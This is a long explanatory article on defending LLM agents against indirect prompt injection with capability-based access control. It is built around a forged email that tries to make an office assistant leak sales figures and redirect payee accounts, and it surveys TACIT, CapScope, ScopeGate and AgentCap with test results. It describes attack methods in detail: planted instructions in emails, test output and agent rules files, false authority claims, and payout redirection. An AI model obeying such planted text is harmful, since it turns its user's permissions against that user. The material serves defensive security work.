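# Capability-based access control for LLM agents that read untrusted content

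## Why can text an agent reads turn its own permissions against its user?

Capability-based access control lets a program use a file, a mailbox or a payment system only if the program holds a capability, which is an unforgeable reference that both identifies the resource and grants the right to use it. Operating-system researchers were building systems that work this way by the 1970s. Security researchers now apply the idea, along with other long-standing methods of access control, to agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT. These agents read text and then act through other software, for instance by sending an email or changing a record.

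Agents need capability-based access control because they read text written by strangers while holding their users' permissions. A stranger who can add a sentence to what the model reads can sometimes get the model to act on it using the user's permissions.

### From a message to an action

An agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program that calls the model in a loop. The program offers the model a set of tools, meaning functions that the program can run on request. Take an office worker, Alex, whose assistant has four of them: `read_mail`, `search_files`, `send_mail` and `update_payee`, which changes the bank account to which Alex's company pays someone. Alex types a request to go through the morning's mail and deal with anything urgent. Then:

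1. The program puts the developer's standing instructions, the descriptions of the four tools and Alex's message into the model's context, the stretch of text from which the model works.
2. The model produces a tool call, a request in a fixed format that the program run `read_mail` with certain arguments. The model only writes the request.
3. The program runs the function under Alex's account and gets the messages back.
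4. The program adds those messages to the same context, below Alex's request, and calls the model again.
5. The model produces another tool call, or an answer for Alex, and the loop goes on until there is an answer.

After step 4, the context contains text from the developer, Alex, and everyone who wrote to Alex that morning. Suppose Priya, a colleague, has sent Alex some sales figures that Marco, in another department, is not allowed to see. An outsider wrote one of the morning's emails and signed it with Priya's name. In it, the outsider asks for the sales figures and for a change to the account number of one of the company's payees.

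The outsider has not broken into anything. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) states the usual assumption that such attackers control content, not code. *CounterSteer* (2026), which proposes a defence inside the model, makes the same assumption. The attacker's words reach the model only through tool results, and the attacker cannot change the developer's instructions, the user's message or the tool descriptions.

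### One stream of text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a likely next one. Everything in the context goes into that single sequence, and developers mark its parts with role tags. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how one tag opens the developer's instructions, another the user's message, and another the output of a tool. Training aims to make the model rank text by its tag, so that it puts the developer's text above the user's and treats tool output as information, never as instructions.

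That ranking is a learned tendency, and nothing in the model enforces it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with an older flaw in programs that query databases using the language SQL. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, the visitor can type SQL and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which give the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never executes the text. An LLM can't separate instructions from data this way, because inside it there is "only ever 'next token'". David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection.

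*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defined this separation for models that answer a single message, and offered a way to estimate it from a model's outputs alone. Ye's group looked at internal activations instead. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the activations. Because the passages were identical across tags, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. The group then took the user's messages from 200 real conversations and wrapped them in the tag for tool output. Across four models, the classifier still gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88 per cent and "tool" no more than 20 per cent, so the tag alone did not determine which role the classifier detected.

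A further experiment linked this to behaviour. An agent had to summarise a web page in which the researchers had planted a request to upload a private file. They kept the request the same but framed it in 212 different ways, some of which simply stated that the user had written what followed. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2 per cent of the time when the request registered least as user text, and 70 per cent of the time when it registered most.

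The models they probed had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so what they found inside those models may not hold for larger ones. Models also differ a good deal in how often they follow malicious instructions. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a test of 27 models in which cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60 per cent of trials on average and flagship models in 19 per cent. One flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, never attempted it. Those averages are given without confidence intervals. A good benchmark score is also weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who keeps trying. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human attackers routinely reached 100 per cent success against models with near-perfect scores. Anyone who gives an agent real permissions should expect the model to sometimes follow text it shouldn't.

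In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the model follows them. (In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions in.) David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces the weakness to combining developer instructions and third-party data in one natural-language context. It adds that the attack can do more harm through an agent than through a chatbot, since planted text can trigger actions or expose private material as well as bias an answer.

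*CounterSteer* distinguishes two ways the attack can succeed. In a tool hijack, the attacker chooses both the tool that the model calls and the content passed to it. For example, `send_mail` runs even though Alex never asked to send anything. In parameter manipulation, the model calls the tool that the user wanted but fills in one of the attacker's values. For example, Alex wants to update a payee, and the model takes the account number from the outsider's email. That would be harder to notice, because a record of which tools ran would look as Alex expected.

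*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) calls the problem in both cases an "authority mismatch". Whoever writes a web page has every right to decide what the page says, but not what a reader's agent does. Likewise, the outsider may email Alex and write anything in the email. The failure occurs when Alex's assistant follows a sentence in the email as an order when it should have reported it to Alex.

### Principals, permissions and the access matrix

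Much of the vocabulary of access control is half a century old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity to which a computer system grants authorizations. Alex and Priya are both principals, and a program or an organisation can be one too. To authenticate is to verify the identity of whoever makes a request. To authorize is to grant a principal access or, for an agent's purposes, to decide whether this principal may perform this action on this resource. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around each protected object, with a guarded door. The guard has to know which users may come in, and each user needs a reliable way to prove who they are.

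Either of the two checks can succeed while the other fails. A correct password shows that the person logging in is Alex, but not that Alex may look at the payroll. The company's rule that Priya may have the sales figures is sound, but it protects nothing if the guard accepts a name at the bottom of an email as proof that the sender is Priya.

Saltzer and Schroeder also list eight design principles. The best known is least privilege, which means that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Alex's assistant violates it by holding `update_payee` while it sorts mail. Another principle, complete mediation, means checking every access to every object. They point out that this requires a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request, but the source is lost when Alex's words and a stranger's end up in the same context.

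In 1971 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described permissions as a table, now known as the access matrix, with a row for each subject and a column for each resource. For Alex's office it might look like this:

| | Sales figures | Alex's mailbox | Payee records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | read | read, send from | read, change |
| Priya | read, edit | write to | none |
| Marco | none | write to | read |
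| Outsider | none | write to | none |

Each column of the table is an access-control list, which the system keeps with the file. The list for the sales figures has Alex and Priya on it. Each row is a capability list, which contains everything one subject may do and is kept with that subject. At any one moment, the two sets of lists contain the same facts, but Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that systems built on them behave differently, because the table leaves out how permissions change over time and how a program refers to the thing it wants. With access-control lists, a program gives a name and the system looks up the right separately, whereas a capability can both identify the thing and carry the right to use it.

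The outsider's row has one entry, the right to send Alex an email, which practically anyone has. The table is correct, but the attack still works because the assistant has no row of its own. It runs under Alex's account, so every call it makes counts as Alex's.

Miller and colleagues use the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. When a program on Unix asks to open a file, it presents no credential. The system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under, and the program cannot specify which of its permissions to use or on whose behalf it is acting. Alex's assistant calls `update_payee` in the same way, and the payment system allows the call because Alex has permission to change payees.

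### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named this kind of failure in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). He tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT, so Tymshare's engineers gave it a permission, the "home files license", that let it write to files in that directory. The company's billing information was also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and Tymshare lost the billing information.

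Hardy goes through the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output into other people's directories, but customers had good reasons to want output there. It could refuse to write into SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and somebody with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse to write to BILL in particular, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone might have to modify the compiler every time a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody granted the compiler its license.

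Meanwhile the rules for opening a file kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler state whether it was opening a file under its own license or the customer's authority. This would have protected BILL, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two authorities, and the system had other kinds of permission besides file access.

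Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its license and the customer who had started it, and had no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its authority. Hardy proposed that the customer pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer with no right to write to BILL could not have supplied a capability for that file.

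In Alex's office, the assistant is the deputy. The outsider, like the customer, supplies the names, here an email address and an account number. The authority is Alex's. Like the home files license, it is broad, always on, and tied to the account regardless of the request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a corrupted chain, in which the assistant treats incoming data as an instruction and uses the user's authority to carry out an action the attacker initiated. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) adds that broad or long-lived permissions make this worse, because a small deviation in what the model follows can then become a transaction or a data leak.

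The agent is harder to protect than the compiler was. Tymshare's customer could choose a file, but the compiler's code determined what happened to it. The outsider can use the email to propose the action as well. Programmers could also, in principle, repair the compiler, whereas David C argues that an LLM is "inherently confusable". On this view, designers can reduce the risk but not remove it, so they should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

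Some writers use "confused deputy" for a different situation, which is closer to Hardy's original. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) considers a properly authenticated user who asks an agent for every employee's salary. Let $R$ be the set of permitted pairs of source and resource. The problem arises when $(\text{user}, \text{HR database}) \notin R$ but $(\text{agent}, \text{HR database}) \in R$, and the agent uses its own rights to fulfil the request. Marco could get the sales figures this way if the company ran one shared assistant with access to everything. Checking each request against the rights of the user who started the task fixes this problem, but it doesn't protect Alex. Alex may read the figures, so $(\text{Alex}, \text{sales figures}) \in R$, and the check passes even though the outsider's text determines where the figures go.

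### Reach, influence and identity

Alex's case raises three questions, and a good answer to one of them can leave the others wide open.

The tools an agent can call limit what a malicious email can make it do. Without `update_payee`, the assistant could not change a payee, whatever the email said. But it could still send out the sales figures with `send_mail`, a tool that an assistant handling urgent mail probably needs.

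Alex's words should be allowed to influence the assistant's actions, such as who receives a file, but a stranger's email should not. David C relays a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when an LLM processes a party's information, its privileges drop to that party's level. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent Alex's assistant from replying to the mail it had just read. Systems that label each piece of data with its source are designed to be less restrictive.

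The email is an example of prompt-borne impersonation, in which someone falsely attributes text to a principal to gain that principal's rights. Priya is allowed to have the sales figures, so an assistant that accepts the signature has an apparently good reason to send them. Properly authenticating the sender would expose this email, but it would not help if the real Priya used her own account to forward, in good faith, a message the outsider had written.

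## What changes when an agent holds capabilities instead of an account's permissions?

Alex's assistant runs under Alex's account, so it can change any payee it names. With capabilities, the assistant can change a payee only if it holds a reference to that payee's record, whatever account it runs under. The outsider's email can't supply that reference because it is only text.

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates the difference with two Unix commands that both copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two strings to the program `cp`, which has to open the files itself. Because the user could have named any file, `cp` needs all of the user's access to the file system. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files and passes the open files to `cat`, which needs no other access to make the copy. Like `cp`, an agent that calls its tools with file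 names and account numbers needs access to everything its user might name.

### Four ways to obtain a reference

Miller and Shapiro defend the object-capability model, which they trace to a 1966 design by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. Everything in the model is an object, whether it is a program, a file, a mailbox or an agent. Objects affect one another only by sending messages, and an object can send a message only to something it holds a reference to. There are four ways to come to hold one:

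1. Initial conditions: some references exist when the system starts. Alex's session, for example, starts with references to Alex's mailbox and to the payee records.
2. Parenthood: an object that creates another receives the only reference to it. When Alex's session starts an assistant, nothing else can yet send that assistant a message.
3. Endowment: the creator can give the new object any of the references that the creator holds. The session might give the assistant the mailbox and keep the payee records back.
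4. Introduction: an object that holds references to two others can send one of them a reference to the other. If Alex later picks a spreadsheet for the assistant to work on, the session sends the assistant a reference to that spreadsheet.

These rules limit what an agent can ever reach, which Miller and Shapiro put as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Suppose each object is a point, and a line joins two points wherever one object holds a reference to the other. Creating an object adds a point whose only lines run to its creator and to things the creator already had lines to. An introduction adds a line between two objects that both already had a line to the introducer. Neither step can join two separate parts of the drawing, so if no chain of lines connects the assistant to a particular payee record, the assistant will never obtain that record.

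In Alex's office a chain does exist, because Alex's session holds references to both the assistant and the payee records. The assistant can access those records only if the session introduces them by passing it a reference. The outsider can write the payee's name in an email, and the model can copy the name into a tool call, but none of the four rules turns a name into a reference. The program that runs the assistant finds no payee record in the assistant's own table of references, so it can't run the call.

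A badly chosen tool can undo the benefits of capabilities. Alex's `search_files` accepts any file name and opens the file with Alex's access, so an assistant that holds a reference only to that tool can still reach every file Alex can, and the confused deputy problem returns. Miller and Shapiro use "permission" for what a program can access directly and "authority" for all the effects it can cause, including through other programs. This assistant has very little permission but a great deal of authority. To keep the benefits of capabilities, a designer has to replace such tools with ones that accept references or work on only one resource.

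### Weakening a capability and taking it back

A plain capability gives full access to an object for as long as its holder keeps it. That is more than Alex wants to give. The assistant should read the morning's mail and answer it, but it has no reason to delete messages or to write to new addresses, and it can stop at lunchtime. Alex's session can arrange this by creating an object that stands between the assistant and the mailbox:

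```
make_mail_access(mailbox):
    target = mailbox

    object limited_mail:
        list():           return target.list()
        read(id):         return target.read(id)
        reply(id, text):  target.send(to = target.read(id).sender, text)

    object off_switch:
        revoke():         target = nothing

    return limited_mail, off_switch
```

The session gives `limited_mail` to the assistant and keeps `off_switch`. Deriving a weaker capability from a stronger one is called attenuation. The assistant can't delete anything, because `limited_mail` has no method for it. It also can't send mail to an address it found in the text of a message, because `reply` takes no address. Both objects use the variable `target`, which nothing outside them can read. Once the session calls `revoke`, every call to `limited_mail` fails, including calls from any other agent the assistant has passed it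 to.

Miller and Shapiro credit this kind of forwarder to Redell, whose *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (1974) studied the conflict between distributing access freely and revoking it later. For decades afterward, other researchers still claimed that capability systems could not revoke access. Miller and colleagues grant that the claim is literally true, since nobody can take away the assistant's reference to `limited_mail`, but the reference is no longer useful after revocation.

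Forwarders make auditing harder. Miller and Shapiro discuss a 1984 proposal to give security officers a list of everyone with permission to access a compromised object. For Alex's mailbox, that list would leave out the assistant, which has permission to access only the forwarder. An auditor would need to know what each forwarder does as well as who holds it.

The weaker capability also leaves Alex exposed to a leak. A reply to the outsider's email goes to the outsider, so if the assistant can also read the sales figures, it can paste them into that reply. The assistant needs both capabilities for its ordinary work, so removing either would stop the leak but also prevent some of that work.

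### TACIT: recording capabilities in a program's types

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of leak by controlling which capabilities code can use while it handles a secret. In the paper's system, TACIT, an agent writes a short Scala 3 program and submits it as the argument of a tool call, rather than calling file or network tools directly. The Scala compiler checks the program before any of it runs. A program that passes can reach files, other programs and the network only through TACIT's library. TACIT treats the cloud-hosted model behind the agent as a possible attacker, so secrets must never enter that model's context.

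The compiler checks programs using types, which describe what kind of value something is, such as a number or a piece of text. It can reject a program that divides a name by a date, for instance. An experimental Scala 3 feature called capture checking adds to each type the set of capabilities that a value retains. A function from text to text has the type `String -> String` if it uses no capabilities, and `String ->{f} String` if it uses a capability `f`, such as an open file. A function of the first kind is pure, meaning that it can compute a result but can't print, write to a file or contact a server.

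Capture checking lets TACIT make file access expire. When an agent writes `requestFileSystem("/sales") { ... }`, the library creates a capability for that folder, and only the code between the braces can use it. An agent might try to keep access by having the block return a function that opens a file later. That function's type would have to include the folder's capability, which the type of a block's result may not include, so the compiler rejects the program. In one test run of TACIT, an agent broke this rule by trying to return a list of file handles. The library, rather than the compiler, checks whether a path lies inside the folder, and it does so while the program is running.

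The owner of the files can mark some folders as classified. The library returns the contents of files in those folders inside a wrapper called `Classified`, and the agent's program has no way to unwrap them. It can pass a pure function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the contents and wraps the result again. Here are two programs modelled on the paper's examples, with Alex's sales figures as the secret. The compiler accepts this one:

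```scala
requestFileSystem("/sales") {
  val figures = readClassified("/sales/q3.csv")
  val summary = chat(figures.map(text => s"Summarise these figures: $text"))
  println(summary)
}
```

The function inside `map` puts a few words before the figures and uses no capability, so it is pure. `chat` then passes the wrapped request to a separate model, which the owner trusts with secrets, and wraps the model's answer.

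The last line prints the summary on two channels. The normal channel goes back to the agent, and so into the untrusted model's context, but it carries only `Classified(****)`. The secure channel goes to Alex's terminal and shows the real summary. Ordinary values look the same on both. The block can also return `summary` for later use, because the wrapped text is not a capability. If Alex then asks how long the summary is, the agent can compute the length with another pure function. Alex will see the number, but the agent will again see only asterisks.

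The compiler rejects this program:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/sales") {
  val figures = readClassified("/sales/q3.csv")
  figures.map(text => println(text))
}
```

Printing requires a capability, so a function that prints has a type such as `String ->{io} Unit`, where `Unit` means that it returns no useful value. But `map` requires the pure type `String -> Unit`, so the compiler reports a mismatch and the program does not run. The compiler gave the same error when an agent in the tests tried to print a GitHub access key from inside `map`, and when another program tried to write classified text to a file there. Requesting new file or network access inside the function also fails, because the request itself needs a capability.

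All of this depends on the types being accurate. Some Scala features, such as unchecked type conversions, let a program drop a capability from a type, so TACIT compiles agents' code in a "safe mode" that forbids them.

If Alex's assistant worked this way, it could still believe the outsider's email, but it would have no plain text of the sales figures to put in the reply. Turning the wrapper into text would produce only asterisks. Priya's forged signature wouldn't help, because in the researchers' design, unwrapping classified data requires a further capability called `CanAccess`, and claiming to be Priya doesn't create one. The wrapper would also stop the assistant from emailing the figures to Priya if Alex really wanted it to. Odersky and colleagues suggest adding rules for data release to TACIT's library, but leave that to future work.

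### How TACIT performed

In their main safety suite, Odersky and colleagues tested the property that TACIT enforces, which is that no classified content reaches the agent's output. The agent worked on a software project with a folder of secrets, including access keys and a database. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with each of 10 injection attacks and added 11 tasks in which the user's own request was malicious, for 131 trials per model. They ran every trial both with the secrets in the `Classified` wrapper and with the secrets as plain text.

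| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials without a leak, with wrapper | 100% | 100% |
| Trials without a leak, no wrapper | 98.5% | 91.6% |
| Legitimate tasks completed, with wrapper | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed, no wrapper | 83.3% | 88.3% |

Without the wrapper, MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in 3 of the 120 injection trials and 8 of the 11 malicious tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every injection even without the wrapper, so the suite shows no benefit against injection for that model. Both of its leaks came from requests where the user falsely claimed authority. The suite's examples of this tactic include a message from a supposed system administrator replacing credentials in an emergency. The wrapper stopped both leaks without anyone having to judge whether the user's claim was true.

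The argument from the type system is stronger evidence than a perfect score on a purpose-built test suite. If the compiler's rules are sound, no program an agent writes can leak classified text through the library, however persuasive the attack. Machine-checked proofs establish soundness for the basic form of capture checking, but not yet for safe mode as a whole. The guarantee also depends on about 1,000 lines of reusable library code being correct.

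Sonnet's score rose from 83.3 to 99.2 per cent with the wrapper, but the wrapper probably didn't make it better at its job. The researchers suspect an artefact of their set-up, because Sonnet often ran past the limit on turns or time, and sometimes stopped to warn the user when it noticed an injection, leaving the task unfinished.

TACIT was also tested on an adapted version of AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection with simulated banking, office, Slack and travel tasks. Across two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high, the benchmark recorded one success in 1,926 attacks. The user had asked the agent to book a particular hotel, and the attacker had planted a review recommending a different one. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews word for word, which TACIT's policy does not forbid because the reviews were public. AgentDojo counted this as a successful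 attack because the other hotel's name appeared in the output.

The near-zero count is due in large part to how the researchers adapted the benchmark. Emails, messages, web pages and reviews all came back as `Classified`, so the agent normally never read the planted text. The agents' instructions also warn that side effects inside `map` happen immediately and advise care over where to "put commits". This suggests that functions inside `map` could call tools such as `sendMoney`, which the purity rule should prevent if those tools count as capabilities. If they could, these results are a better test of hiding untrusted text from the agent than of the type system.

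TACIT's completion rates ranged from 40.0 per cent on Slack tasks with Gemini to 68.6 per cent on travel tasks with o4-mini-high. Odersky and colleagues call this comparable to CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks data while a program runs, although on office tasks with o4-mini-high TACIT completed 52.9 per cent and CaMeL completed 81.4 per cent. They report no figures for the same models without a defence, so it isn't clear how much the protection reduced completion rates.

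Two other benchmarks do compare agents that write Scala with agents that make ordinary tool calls. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer, all three models tested did slightly better with Scala. The gains ranged from 0.8 percentage points (DeepSeek V3.2 on airline tasks) to 3.7 (gpt-oss-120b on retail tasks). The researchers credit the clearer structure of typed results and the compiler's error messages. At most 7.93 per cent of the agents' programs needed a second attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7 per cent with Scala and 43.3 per cent without, a difference of five bugs that could easily be chance. Using an unfamiliar and stricter language does not seem to have hurt these agents' performance much.

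### Why a secret token in the context is a poor capability

Most agents don't write Scala. Their models write tool calls as text, which can't contain an object reference. One substitute is to generate a long random token for each resource, put the tokens in the model's context, and run a tool call only if it includes the right one. An outsider couldn't guess a token, so the tokens would be unforgeable in that sense. Some operating systems have used these "password capabilities", and Miller and colleagues give Amoeba as an example.

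Anyone who learns a token can use it. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, access to data is "knowledge limited rather than permission limited". In Alex's assistant, the token would be in the same context as the outsider's email. If the email led the model to copy the token into a reply, the recipient could use the mailbox. A token can be sent anywhere text can, whereas an object in the object-capability model can pass a reference only to something it already has a reference to.

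Miller and colleagues examine an older form of this problem, which Boebert described in 1984. In his example, a program cleared to read secret files must not write to public ones. A less trusted program stores its own capability for writing to a public file as ordinary data. The cleared program reads that data, obtains the capability, and can then copy secrets into the public file. The attack works in any system that doesn't separate capabilities from data, and everything in a model's context is data. Tokens also would not stop the model from making a bad choice, because it would still decide which token to present after reading the outsider's email.

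*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that keeps permissions outside the model's context. The model still refers to files and commands by name. Before running each call, the surrounding program, or harness, looks up the permissions in a table that the model can neither read nor change. Because the model uses names, the paper calls CapScope a reference monitor, a component that checks every request, rather than an object-capability system.

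An entry in the table is a pair $\text{Cap}[e, \varphi]$. Here $e$ is a kind of effect (reading, writing or executing) and $\varphi$ is a test on the arguments, for example whether a path lies inside a certain folder. An entry covers a call if the call has effect $e$ and its arguments pass $\varphi$. One entry is at most as broad as another if both have the same effect and every argument that passes the first test also passes the second:

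$$\text{Cap}[e, \varphi'] \preceq \text{Cap}[e, \varphi] \quad \text{when} \quad \forall a.\ \varphi'(a) \Rightarrow \varphi(a)$$

CapScope fills and uses the tables as follows:

1. Before the agent reads any files, a separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, without their contents. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary code checks the prediction and freezes it as a ceiling for the whole task.
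3. When the main agent delegates part of the work to another agent, it proposes permissions for that agent. The harness may add some that the role requires, then discards any that no entry in the ceiling covers.
4. Each agent has its own table, and the harness refuses any call that the calling agent's table doesn't cover.

The separate tables matter when different agents read different things. In the researchers' example, a developer asks for failing login tests to be fixed. One agent runs the tests and another edits the source code. An attacker has planted an official-looking request in the test output, asking for a signing key in a source file to be replaced. The new key would let the attacker forge logins. A single policy for the whole task has to allow changes to source files, because the fix requires them. CapScope gives that permission only to the editing agent, so the agent that reads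 the planted request can't carry it out.

Bouras and colleagues compared CapScope with three other forms of access control. They tested each form in 75 runs with the model qwen3.5-flash, three for each combination of five small Python repairs and five places to plant text.

| Access control | Runs in which planted action executed | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
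| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope, one table per agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions barely helped, because the planted instructions were for everyday programming actions, such as writing to a project file. With CapScope, the model still proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, and the harness allowed it in three. All three began with text in `AGENTS.md`, a project file of instructions that agents load automatically. The researchers attribute such failures to permissions broader than the subtask needed, and to planted text that influenced the subtask the main agent delegated and therefore the permissions it granted. The ceiling limits this influence but does not eliminate it.

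CapScope's runs took more than twice as long on average as unrestricted ones. The median was 208 seconds, and five runs that hit the 900-second limit pulled the mean up. Agents often repeated a refused call, which a person supervising them could have stopped. Of the seven failed repairs, two failed because the initial prediction left out permission to edit the necessary file. In two others, the test-running agent worked out the right edit, but the work never went back to an agent that could make it. The last three had passing tests but ran out of time. The experiment did not include larger jobs, which would be harder to predict from a request and a list of file names.

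### What a capability cannot prevent

Both TACIT and CapScope lose some control when an agent starts another program. TACIT's compiler checks the agent's Scala code but not the commands that code launches, so protection there depends on the list of permitted commands. In CapScope, permission to run the testing tool `pytest` is also permission to run whatever code a contributor has put in the project, because `pytest` loads it. CapScope also lets agents use search commands such as `grep`, which can read files outside an agent's reading permission, so the CapScope paper does not claim that the system keeps data confidential. Both papers recommend running agents in a sandbox, which restricts a process and anything it starts.

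Secrets can also leak through timing. A pure function can't print a secret, but it can take longer to run if the secret's first letter is A. An agent that measures the delay learns whether the first letter is A, and it can repeat the test for the next letter. TACIT does not cover timing leaks.

Capabilities don't stop parameter manipulation either, because the agent misuses a capability it should have. When Alex wants to update one supplier's account number, the session can give the assistant a capability for only that supplier's record, but the assistant may still enter the outsider's number. Catching this requires checking the account number itself before the call runs.

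## Who decides whether one particular tool call may run?

When Alex asks for a supplier's bank details to be updated and the assistant proposes a call to `update_payee` with the outsider's account number, the program that runs the assistant can check three things before it makes the change:

- Tool exposure: does the assistant have `update_payee` among its tools?
- Schema validation: do the arguments have the right form, such as an account number with the right number of digits?
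- Per-call authorization: may this assistant, working for Alex, give this supplier this account number?

Limiting which tools are exposed to the model doesn't block the call, because Alex's task needs this tool. Schema validation doesn't block it either, because the thief's account number has a valid format. If the program checks nothing else, the model decides whether the call runs, and it has just read the outsider's email.

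### What three frameworks check by default

In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of two general-purpose agent frameworks, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Zuvic read the public source code at fixed versions and followed each tool call from the model's output to the moment the tool runs. By default, none of the three had a check in ordinary code that examines the actual argument values and refuses the call if anything goes wrong.

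| Framework | Version audited | Default controls | What reaches the tool without authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain / LangGraph | commits 00ad96c / bdb323e | tool name, and usually the form of the arguments | all argument values |
| LlamaIndex | v0.14.23, commit 520aa4e | tool name | all argument values |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | commits 0b4961f and f54c9e6 | list of permitted actions, scope of the access key | amount, customer, payment and other values |

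Developers can add the missing check themselves. LangChain, for example, has an optional component that pauses for human approval. Mellafe Zuvic therefore presents the findings as a gap that developers have to fill and does not claim a vulnerability in any of the products. The audit left out Stripe's remote server, which may apply its own checks.

In a small demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account in a mock payment system. LangChain made the change, and a companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result. Real models do propose such calls. In a simulated payment agent, glm-4.5-air and gpt-4o-mini each attempted the unauthorised payout in all ten trials when the planted text resembled a routine finance update.

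### ScopeGate: five stages and a fixed policy

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a piece of ordinary code that sits between the model and the tools. It takes a proposed call and a policy, and works through five stages:

1. Scope: if the policy does not list the tool, deny.
2. Authorization: for each argument that the policy restricts, deny if the value is not in the set of allowed values. The outsider's account number fails here.
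3. Money ceiling: if the tool moves money, deny unless the amount is a finite number between zero and the tool's limit.
4. Idempotency: if the policy requires an idempotency key for this tool, deny if there isn't one. Trusted code supplies this key, which lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice.
5. Default deny: allow the call only if it has passed every stage, and treat any error as a denial.

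The third stage checks whether the amount is within range because an earlier version used a simpler comparison that let through the special value NaN ("not a number"). In most programming languages, any test of whether NaN is larger than another value returns false.

No part of the policy may come from a model's output. Text planted in an email can change the account number that the model proposes, so ScopeGate checks that number against a list the model can't change. If the model could add to the list, the same email could corrupt the list too. Mellafe Zuvic applies this rule to every stage of the policy, including drafting before deployment, and requires the policy to stay fixed for the whole conversation.

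ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get a forbidden call past it. These used tricks such as look-alike characters, invisible spaces and misspelt tool names. In a second test, a model acting as the attacker received the reason for each refusal and tried again, for 40 rounds. It produced 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate denied them all. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls.

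A bug-free check against a fixed list should score like this, so these tests mainly check for bugs. One independent author wrote both the gate and the tests, and the payments were mock. The tests also included only ten legitimate calls. A gate that wrongly denied one legitimate call in five on average would still allow all ten about one time in nine.

Alex's harder problem is that a list of verified accounts won't contain the new account number, because `update_payee` is meant for entering numbers the company has not used before. Someone would have to verify the number and add it to the list by another route before the assistant could enter it.

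### AgentCap: authority for one request

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses a rule about where a value came from, so it doesn't need a list of every permitted value. In the AgentCap system, an agent has no standing permission to use its tools. The model proposes a call and states an intent, chosen from a fixed set. A policy engine, again ordinary code, decides whether to issue a signed token for that request, and a separate gateway verifies the token before the tool runs.

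A rule for `update_payee`, modelled on the paper's banking example, might look like this:

```
grant update_payee {
  action: write
  resource: "payees/bank_details"
  intent: [change_supplier_account]
  trust: >= 0.8
  requires: [read_payee]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  deny_groups: [financial_write]
  bound_params: [account_number]
}
```

The token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. Stealing it would be of little use to another agent, because the gateway also checks which agent presents it. The engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

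1. The engine has not shut the agent out for earlier behaviour.
2. The requested capability is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Each protected argument, here `account_number`, has an acceptable source.
4. The policy permits the stated intent.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds valid tokens for any prerequisites, here `read_payee`.
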